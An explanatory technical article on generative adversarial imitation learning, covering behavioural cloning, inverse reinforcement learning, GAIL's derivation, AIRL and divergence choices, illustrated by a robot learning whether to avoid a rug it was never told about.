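# Generative adversarial imitation learning: what it recovers from demonstrations and which implicit behaviour it misses

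## Learning behaviour from demonstrations: the basic ideas

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert can be a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained program. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify, and have applied it to steering cars, flying helicopters and playing computer games. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), trains a program to act so that a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. On simulated control tasks, the trained program often scores nearly as well as the expert. It is harder to say whether the program also picks up the expert's habits that no score measures.

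### A robot, a charger and a rug

Suppose a small robot is in a room divided into squares. Its charger is six steps away in a straight line, but a rug covers three of the squares in between, and a wall runs along one side of the rug. A person drives the robot to the charger many times by remote control, always going round the rug on the open side, through the three squares beside it, which takes eight steps instead of six.

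A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the square the robot stands on. An *action* is a choice open to the robot, here a step to a neighbouring square. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

A *reward* is a number attached to what the robot does in a state. Suppose the step that reaches the charger earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the run then ends. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory, and most methods *discount* it, which means that they multiply later rewards by higher powers of a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

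$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: distant rewards are less certain, and the sum stays finite even when a task never ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the driver's route returns $0.99^7$, about 0.932, and the straight route over the rug returns $0.99^5$, about 0.951, so the driver's habit is a small mistake under this reward.

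*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to raise the return. An imitator receives only demonstrations and never observes the reward function, but researchers usually judge it by its return under that function.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to copy the driver is *behavioural cloning*. It cuts the recorded trajectories into pairs, each a state and the action the driver took there, and trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the state. For $M$ pairs and a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, a standard choice is to minimise

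$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j),$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to what the driver did. The robot need not move at all during training. As Santana points out, the formula treats the pairs as independent and so ignores how consecutive actions hang together.

When the robot drives itself, a wheel slip or one wrong action from the policy can take it to the edge of the rug, where the driver never went. No recorded pair covers that situation, so the network's output is unreliable, and another wrong action takes the robot even further from the situations in the recordings. Dean Pomerleau met this problem in 1988 with a neural network that steered a van. Human drivers kept to the road, so the network had no examples of getting back onto it.

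Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as a short theorem. Suppose the cloned policy $\pi$ errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert policy $\pi^*$ visits, and a run lasts $T$ steps. Then for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, with $J$ the expected total cost,

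$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

Roughly, the robot has a chance $\epsilon$ on each of $T$ steps of leaving the situations covered by the demonstrations, after which it may incur the full cost on every remaining step. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake added cost only on the step where it happened. Ross and colleagues also cite problems in which the cost does grow this fast.

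The theorem holds for any cost, so it also applies to the rug. If each step on the rug has a cost of 1, the theorem limits how often the clone steps there, even though the clone was never told about rugs. Cloning tries to copy every action and has no information about which ones earn reward. If the clone loses the habit of going round the rug, the likely causes are drift and too little data.

One remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues that runs the learned policy, collects the expert's actions for the states it reaches, adds them to the data and trains again. The extra cost is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states the learner visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. GAIL instead has the policy practise in the environment without querying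 the expert.

Later results on the $T^2$ dependence are mixed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the logarithmic loss above can be independent of the task's length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the learner can represent the expert's policy and reuse its parameters across time steps. In their experiments on a simulated walker, the gap to the expert did not widen on longer runs. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found a strong dependence on length, and suggests that the cause may lie more in the learner's inability to represent the expert than in a shortage of data.

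Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, as wheel speeds are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that any smooth, deterministic imitator can fail badly even in some stable systems, where small disturbances die out by themselves. The imitator's error when it runs exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result covers methods that learn from demonstrations alone, so it does not apply to GAIL, which also learns by acting in the environment. Cloning may also avoid the failure if the demonstrations are well spread or the policy is more elaborate.

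Roboticists still mostly use behavioural cloning. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report that nearly every recent large-scale robot policy predicts and executes several actions at a time, and they find that this reduces compounding error. However, a low error on the recorded actions still does not guarantee success. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet.

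### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Cloning copies what the driver did and leaves open why. *Inverse reinforcement learning* goes after the why. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, and reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. The attraction is that a reward can carry over to a new room where the old actions are useless. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For large problems they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of the state:

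$$R(s) = \alpha_1 \phi_1(s) + \alpha_2 \phi_2(s) + \dots$$

Here $\phi_1$ might be 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere, and $\phi_2$ might be 1 on the rug. The learner has to find the weights $\alpha$.

Ng and Russell also noticed that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, gives the extreme example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the driver's.

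The rug supplies a less silly example. Keep the 1 for reaching the charger and compare two additions to it:

- **"The rug is bad."** Each step onto the rug loses 0.1. The straight route now returns about 0.657, and the long way, still at 0.932, is better.
- **"The long way is good."** The rug itself carries no penalty, but each step onto one of the three squares beside it earns 0.009. The long way now returns about 0.958 against 0.951 for the straight route. (The bonus is too small to make waiting on those squares worthwhile.)

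Even a thousand perfect demonstrations in this room would not distinguish between the two rewards. But if the rug were moved sideways onto those three squares, the robot should drive straight to the charger under the first reward and take its old route, which now runs over the rug, under the second.

An expert who sometimes slips gives more away. Much of the modern theory assumes an expert who picks better actions more often but not always, with probabilities that depend on how much better they are in the long run. The frequency of each slip then carries information about its cost. Even so, part of the reward stays hidden, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out exactly which part. Two rewards $r$ and $\tilde r$ lead to the same behaviour if and only if, for some function $\Phi$ of the state,

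$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over where the action may lead. The simplest case is a constant $\Phi$, which adds the same amount to every reward. In a task that never ends, a fine of 1 for each step on the rug and a payment of 1 for each step off it therefore produce identical behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one more freedom: the reward can take any value where the expert's runs never go.

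*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity remains even in the limit of infinite data of the same kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed, again for an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve it if the reward stays the same. Watching the driver after somebody has moved the rug is an experiment of this type.

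A more mundane difficulty, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, is that the features a researcher picks inevitably miss things the expert cared about. If the only features are speed and distance to the charger, no choice of weights can express a preference about a rug.

### Generative adversarial networks

GAIL skips the separate step of recovering a reward and instead adapts a method for generating data such as images. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, introduced this method, which trains two neural networks against each other. The *generator* turns random noise into samples. The *discriminator* receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between training the discriminator to tell them apart and training the generator to produce samples that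 the discriminator gives a high probability of being real. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{real}}(x) / (p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x))$ for a sample $x$, where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the densities of real and generated samples. This output is one half everywhere when the two distributions match. Training often stops short of this point, and a common failure is *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in the real data. In GAIL, a policy replaces the generator, and the discriminator classifies pairs of states and actions.

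### Reward-relevant features and implicit behaviour

A *reward-relevant feature* is an aspect of behaviour that changes the return. For the robot, these features are whether it reaches the charger and, because of discounting, how many steps it takes. *Implicit behaviour* is a regularity in the demonstrations that the reward does not measure, such as going round the rug. This differs from "implicit imitation", the term Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* for imitation from recordings that show the expert's states but not the actions. According to the same survey, some tasks require the expert's precise path while others allow any path to a similar result, and the demonstrations alone do not reveal which kind of task it is. The robot's demonstrations therefore do not show whether it has to go round the rug.

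Implicit behaviour comes in three kinds, which put different demands on a learner:

- **Reaching a place.** The driver always calls at the window on the way to the charger, though the reward pays nothing for it. Every demonstration contains the window, so the learner has positive examples to copy.
- **Keeping out of a place.** This is the rug. The evidence is an absence: the rug squares never occur in the data, and neither do plenty of harmless squares that the driver had no reason to visit. A line of research called constraint inference tries to recover such prohibitions explicitly.
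- **Patterns that show only over a whole trajectory or between demonstrators.** The driver calls at the window before the door and never after it. Or, in a room with space on both sides of the rug, one driver passes it on the left and another on the right. No single pair of state and action displays a pattern like this.

In human demonstrations, a person's actions can depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that what the robot had observed ten steps earlier predicted the person's current action better than the current observation did. Reaction time may explain some of this. Whatever the cause, a policy that uses only the current state cannot reproduce this dependence.

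The kinds can also interfere with one another. If cloning minimises squared error to fit a single steering angle to the two drivers who pass the rug on different sides, the best fit is the average of left and right, which is straight ahead. The clone then drives over the rug, so averaging out the difference between the drivers also loses their shared habit of avoiding it.

Whether a behaviour is implicit depends on the reward used to score the imitator. If only reaching the charger is rewarded, a robot that learned from the original driver but goes straight over the rug gets a return of 0.951. This is 102% of the driver's return, because the robot's route is two steps shorter. With the added penalty of 0.1 per step on the rug, the same trajectory gets 0.657, about 70% of the driver's return. The penalty makes going round the rug a reward-relevant feature, although the robot, which was trained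 without either reward, behaves exactly as before.

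## How the adversarial method works and what it tries to match

GAIL trains a policy to match how often the expert takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon derived this target from inverse reinforcement learning. They asked which policy results from inferring a reward and then training on it, and found a way to train that policy without computing the reward.

### From inferred costs to visit frequencies

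Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They start from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues, which looks for the cost function $c$ that solves

$$\max_c \Big( \min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] \Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]$ is the expected discounted total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher the more randomly the policy chooses its actions. For a given cost function, the inner minimisation finds the policy that best balances low cost against high entropy. The outer maximisation then finds a cost function under which even that policy does badly compared with the expert. Running reinforcement learning on the resulting cost function solves the inner problem again.

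Earlier methods built the cost from a short list of features, but Ho and Ermon let it be any function of state and action. Such a flexible cost can overfit a handful of demonstrations, so they subtract a convex penalty $\psi(c)$, called a *regulariser*.

The next step is to describe a policy by where it goes. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

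the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. For the driver, the final step onto the charger comes after seven others and so has a weight of $0.99^7$, or 0.932. Every pair on the rug has a weight of 0. The expected total of any cost is then a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, and the same goes for rewards: the charger step pays 1, so the driver's return is 0.932, as before.

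An occupancy measure has to respect the layout of the room, because the robot can only be on a square if it started there or arrived from a neighbouring one. In symbols, with $p_0$ the distribution of starting states,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

Any non-negative $\rho$ that satisfies this equation belongs to exactly one policy, which is $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$. (On a square with no visits the fraction is 0/0, so the occupancy measure leaves open what the policy would do if someone put the robot there.)

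Written in terms of $\rho$, the problem is convex, and the minimum and maximum can change places without affecting the answer. Once the policy is on the outside, the terms that contain the cost are

$$\max_c \; \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\big)\, c(s,a) - \psi(c),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. This expression is known as the convex conjugate of $\psi$, written $\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)$. Inferring a cost and then training on it therefore yields the policy that solves

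$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E).$$

So the two-stage procedure amounts to bringing the learner's visit frequencies close to the expert's, and the choice of $\psi$ determines the distance measure.

### Three choices of regulariser

If $\psi$ is constant, the distance is zero for an exact match and infinite for anything else, so the learner has to reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The inferred costs, one for each state-action pair, hold the learner to the expert's frequencies. Ho and Ermon reject this version as impractical. It sets one constraint for each state-action pair, and in a large environment a finite set of demonstrations never visits most of those pairs. An exact match would forbid all the unvisited pairs simply for lack of data. The robot would avoid the rug, but also every harmless square that the driver never happened to cross.

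A second choice restricts the cost to weighted sums of chosen features, which reproduces an older family of methods called apprenticeship learning. In the version by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, the distance is the gap between the learner's and the expert's average feature values. This scales well to large environments, but the learner can match every average and still behave differently from the expert. The method can miss any implicit behaviour that no feature describes, and a reader can tell in advance from the list of features which behaviours are at risk.

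GAIL uses a third regulariser, which allows any cost that is negative everywhere and charges for it according to its values on the expert's data:

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-c(s,a) - \ln(1 - e^{c(s,a)})\big].$$

The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as $c = \ln(1 - D)$, with $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The charge then becomes $-\ln(1-D) - \ln D$. Inserted into the expression for $\psi^*$, its first part cancels the term $-\rho_E \ln(1-D)$, which leaves

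$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln(1 - D(s,a))].$$

This is the objective of a classifier that has to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, with $D$ the probability that a pair came from the expert. It is also the discriminator's objective in a generative adversarial network. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round. Santana notes that most modern code uses the convention followed here.)

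GAIL is not limited to a list of features, because the discriminator $D$ can in principle be any function. In practice, $D$ is a neural network, and only the differences between learner and expert that it detects affect training.

### The best discriminator, on three squares

Treat the occupancy measures as shares of time that add up to 1. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator then has the same form as in a generative adversarial network:

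$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Suppose there are only three squares and actions do not matter. The expert divides its time 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 between them, and the learner 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best discriminator $D$ outputs $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ on the first square, $0.3/0.6 = 0.50$ on the second and $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$ on the third. The reward that follows from Ho and Ermon's cost is $-\ln(1-D)$, which is 0.34, 0.69 and 1.25 on the three squares. The reward is therefore highest on the third square, where the learner spends less time than the expert.

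Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives, apart from a constant $2 \ln 2$, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two occupancy measures:

$$D_{JS} = D_{KL}\Big(\rho_\pi \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{\rho_\pi + \rho_E}{2}\Big) + D_{KL}\Big(\rho_E \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{\rho_\pi + \rho_E}{2}\Big).$$

$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $P$ of $\ln(P/Q)$. $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two measures agree and $2\ln 2$, about 1.39, if they share no state-action pairs. For the three squares it is 0.13. Many texts define $D_{JS}$ as half this quantity. GAIL's full objective is to minimise $D_{JS} - \lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours randomness in the policy $\pi$.

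### The training loop

Nobody knows the occupancy measures of a real task, so the algorithm works from samples. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it gives the expert's pairs a higher probability and the new pairs a lower one.
3. Give each new pair the reward $-\ln(1 - D(s,a))$.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards.

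In the last step, each action gets credit for its own reward and the rewards that follow it. This is the main difference from behavioural cloning. A robot that has slipped to the edge of the rug gets little reward there and more once it returns to the squares the driver used, so it can learn to recover even though no recording shows a recovery.

The three squares also show why the policy and discriminator updates have to alternate. If the rewards stayed at 0.34, 0.69 and 1.25, and the learner could divide its time freely, the best policy would spend all of it on the third square, which would match the demonstrations less closely than before. Ho and Ermon therefore use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the size of each policy update, and update the discriminator in between. As the learner's share of the third square rises towards 0.5, the reward there falls towards 0.69,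 the value it has everywhere once the shares agree.

The method needs a lot of interaction with the environment. On most of the simulated walking and running tasks, Ho and Ermon used 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million in all, and on a simulated humanoid they used 75 million. That was about as much as TRPO had needed to train the experts on the true reward. They expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training considerably. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, along with more than 50 design choices in all, training over 500,000 agents. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, because the discriminator and the value estimates still started from random weights, and the overall gain was very small in most environments.

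### Three ways to turn the discriminator into a reward

Later work often replaces $-\ln(1-D)$ with $\ln D$ or with the difference $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$. With the best discriminator, the difference is equal to $\ln(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, the logarithm of how much more often the expert visits a pair than the learner does. The three forms give these values on the three squares:

| | Expert 0.2, learner 0.5 | Both 0.3 | Expert 0.5, learner 0.2 | Range |
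|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 to 1 |
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0 to $\infty$ |
| $\ln D$ | −1.25 | −0.69 | −0.34 | $-\infty$ to 0 |
| $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | $-\infty$ to $\infty$ |

All three forms rank the squares in the same order, but they differ at the extremes. The driver never enters the rug, so if the robot does, the best discriminator outputs 0 there. Under $-\ln(1-D)$ the robot then gets a reward of 0, the lowest this form can give, so the rug is unattractive only because other squares give more. The other two forms give an unbounded penalty. At a window that the driver always visits and the robot hardly ever does, $D$ is close to 1, so $-\ln(1-D)$ and the difference give a very large reward, whereas $\ln D$ only rises towards 0. However large the reward, the policy learns about it only if the robot sometimes reaches the window.

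Papers differ on which of these rewards they call "the GAIL reward". Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe GAIL with $\ln D$ and conclude that its reward only discourages the learner from visiting a region more than the expert does. This fits $\ln D$, which is nearly flat wherever the expert's share is much larger, but not the $-\ln(1-D)$ of the 2016 algorithm, which is nearly flat where the learner's share is much larger.

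In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ did best with demonstrations from trained programs, and $-\ln(1-D)$ did best with human ones. Part of the contrast between reward forms is unrelated to imitation, because an always-positive reward favours long runs and an always-negative one favours short runs.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Once the learner matches the expert, GAIL's discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and no usable reward is left. If someone then moves the walls, there is a policy for the old room and nothing from which to train a new one. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to keep the reward. Their method, AIRL, builds the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

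$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The policy trains on $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which equals $f - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, $D$ is still one half, but $f$ equals $\ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ retains information about the expert.

AIRL splits $f$ into $g$ and $h$ to deal with the ambiguity of rewards. It keeps $g$ as the reward and uses $h$ to absorb the terms that don't affect behaviour in the training environment but can spoil the reward where actions have different effects. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect, a recovered reward that also depends only on the state equals the true one up to a constant. The recovered reward then remains valid no matter how the effects of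 actions change.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested whether AIRL's learned rewards still work when the environment changes. In the first test, the open passage in a maze moved from the left to the right after training. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. When the reward could also depend on actions, it favoured the old path, which was now blocked. In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's old policy. On ordinary benchmarks, where nothing changes after training, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well.

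AIRL does not show whether the driver dislikes the rug or likes the longer route. Its proof assumes we know the expert's action probabilities in every state, but if the driver never touches the rug, the demonstrations don't provide those probabilities for states on the rug.

Later authors have raised several other doubts:

- **Rewards that depend on actions.** Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rewards for walking and running tasks usually include a penalty for large movements, which a state-only reward cannot express. The benchmark results of Fu and colleagues fit this objection. On a simulated running "cheetah", AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one.
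- **Weak imitation.** Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, re-implemented AIRL and, despite heavy tuning, got at most 19% of the expert's return on four tasks and 1% or less on three of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got good imitation by updating the policy several times for each update of the discriminator, using an algorithm called soft actor-critic. Ni and colleagues had used soft actor-critic too, so the extra updates or some other detail of the implementation presumably explains the gap. Orsini and colleagues found that including the policy's action probabilities in the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance.
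- **A gap in the theorem.** Zhang and colleagues also give a counterexample with three states. From the middle state the system can move to either outer state or stay put, and it never leaves an outer state once it is there. This meets the condition of Fu and colleagues, yet the reward is not determined. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter condition on the matrix of transition probabilities, but their derivation solves the equations only for the case in which the recovered and true rewards already agree, so it is weak as a guarantee.

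In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that the stricter condition almost always holds when there are many states. Their main argument assumes that transition probabilities are drawn at random, so any state can lead to any other. That assumption doesn't fit a robot that can only move to a neighbouring square, although they report similar results when they take some obstacles into account.

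### Other divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one member of a large family. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the *f-divergence* between expert and learner is

$$D_f(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, f\big(q(s,a)\big), \qquad q(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a) / \rho_\pi(s,a).$$

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) summarises how this leads to an adversarial method. Every f-divergence is the maximum of an expression that can be estimated from samples, so a discriminator network can be trained to maximise that expression while the policy is trained to minimise it. Ghasemipour and colleagues used this to compare several methods. In their classification, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence and AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E)$. They added their own method, FAIRL,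 for the forward KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi)$. Ni and colleagues disagree about AIRL, which they classify as an approximation, with biased weights, to a forward KL divergence between whole trajectories.

These divergences treat the rug and the window differently. Suppose first that the robot spends 1% of its time on the rug, which is about what crossing it in one run out of forty amounts to. Suppose next that it never visits a window at which the driver spends 1% of the time. If the robot otherwise divides its time as the driver does, the divergences are:

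| | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of time on the rug | 0.007 | $\infty$ | 0.010 |
| Misses the window | 0.007 | 0.010 | $\infty$ |

The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the robot ever visits a place the expert never goes, and the forward KL divergence is infinite if the robot misses any place the expert does go. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives both mistakes the same small penalty, half a percent of its maximum. With finite data and a smooth network, the infinite penalties become large finite ones at best, so the table describes the objectives and not what a trained robot will do.

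FAIRL's reward shows how much the direction can matter. With $\ell = \ln D - \ln(1-D)$, the reward is $-\ell e^{\ell}$, which is 0 where expert and learner match and also approaches 0 where the learner goes and the expert never does. Ghasemipour and colleagues observe that the learner gets almost no penalty for visiting a region far more than the expert does, but a severe one for visiting it less. On their four tasks, FAIRL did about as well as AIRL. But Orsini and colleagues found it much worse than the other reward forms in a first round of experiments, and suspect that the exponential makes some rewards far too large.

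Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL to find out why adversarial methods beat cloning. Both FAIRL and cloning minimise a forward KL divergence, but cloning compares only the action probabilities in states the expert visited and has no term for which states the learner reaches. With four demonstrations of the simulated ant, thinned to every twentieth step, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Since FAIRL and cloning use the same direction of divergence, the researchers conclude that the gain comes mainly from matching the states. They leave open whether the direction also matters, and say that testing this would need experts who do the task in several different ways.

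If matching states accounts for most of the method's success, the target distribution need not come from demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to match a hand-drawn distribution that was uniform over part of a table. The arm learned to push a block around that part without letting it cross the boundary. Similarly, Ni and colleagues argue that in a safety-critical task it may be easier to state that the expert never visits certain states than to tune a penalty for them. An objective based on state frequencies can therefore express a prohibition, at least when someone specifies it explicitly.

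Ni and colleagues' f-IRL combines this kind of matching with a reward that stays fixed after training. It trains a policy on the current reward, estimates which states the policy visits too rarely or too often, and adjusts the reward to correct this. The reward depends only on the state and needs no separate shaping term. Policies trained from scratch on the learned reward reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four tasks. On the ant with disabled legs, f-IRL scored 141, compared with 130 for AIRL and 146 for an older maximum-entropy method.

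### What a perfect match would preserve

If training succeeds completely, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's. The two then have the same return under the task's reward and under every other reward that depends only on the state and action, because each return is a sum weighted by the same frequencies. One such reward is a penalty of 1 for each step on the rug. The robot never incurs this penalty because the driver never does. If the robot's policy had any chance of entering the rug, its occupancy measure would be positive there and would differ from the driver's.

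The robot also goes to the window as often as the driver does. Only one policy produces a given occupancy measure, so a robot that matches the driver's measure takes each action with the same probability as the driver in every state the driver visits. Since it also starts from the same places, its runs follow the same distribution. This holds whether or not the task's reward function rewards going to the window or penalizes rugs.

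The argument assumes a fully observed Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next and the learner can observe all of it. It also assumes that the expert chooses actions based only on the current state, because habits that depend on what happened earlier in a run may not show up in the occupancy measure. The discriminator's inputs must include the robot's position, or it cannot distinguish the rug from the floor beside it.

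Where these conditions hold, if GAIL loses a habit of reaching or avoiding a place, the cause has to be the approximations rather than the ideal objective. The sample of demonstrations may be too small, the network may miss some differences, or training may stop short of a match. The entropy term can also contribute, because any $\lambda$ above 0 sacrifices some accuracy for randomness, but Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to 0 on all tasks except one, a simulated reaching arm.

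A near match also guarantees much less than a perfect one. The robot that crosses the rug in one run out of forty is within about 0.007 of the driver in Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its average return is very slightly higher. Finding the lapse requires counting the runs that touch the rug.

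## How close the match gets with few demonstrations and a limited discriminator

A trained policy can fall short of the ideal match because of its discriminator, its data or its training dynamics, and any of these can make it miss a habit present in the demonstrations.

### What a limited discriminator can enforce

Suppose the robot patrols its room without end, and the discriminator's only input is its speed. The driver spends 80% of the time at full speed and 20% at half speed, and never touches the rug. The robot matches that split but spends 10% of its time on the rug. The best discriminator outputs one half at both speeds, so the reward is the same everywhere and gives no penalty for time on the rug. If the task reward depends only on speed, the robot does exactly as well as the driver. If the task instead penalises each step on the rug by 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot's return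 is about 10 lower than the driver's.

The environment sometimes makes such a habit detectable. If the rug slowed the wheels to a third speed that never occurs in the demonstrations, the discriminator would detect the rug from the speed alone.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove a general version of this. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of functions that the discriminator network can represent, and treat occupancy measures as shares of time. The proof uses a simplified objective, the "neural network distance", which is the largest difference in average value that any function in the set can find:

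$$d_{\mathcal{D}}(\rho_E, \rho_\pi) = \max_{w \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, w(s,a).$$

Suppose the task's true reward is a weighted sum $r = c_0 + c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + \dots$ of functions in $\mathcal{D}$. The constant $c_0$ cancels, because both sets of shares add up to 1. Each other term contributes at most $|c_i|$ times the distance, provided that $\mathcal{D}$ also contains the negative of each function. A discounted task adds these differences up over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so

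$$\text{gap in return} \;\le\; \frac{|c_1| + |c_2| + \dots}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\mathcal{D}}(\rho_E, \rho_\pi).$$

The theorem does not cover a penalty for the rug, however small the distance gets, because no weighted sum of functions of speed equals that penalty. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that, in adversarial imitation generally, closing the gap over a class of rewards controls performance on the tasks that the class represents.

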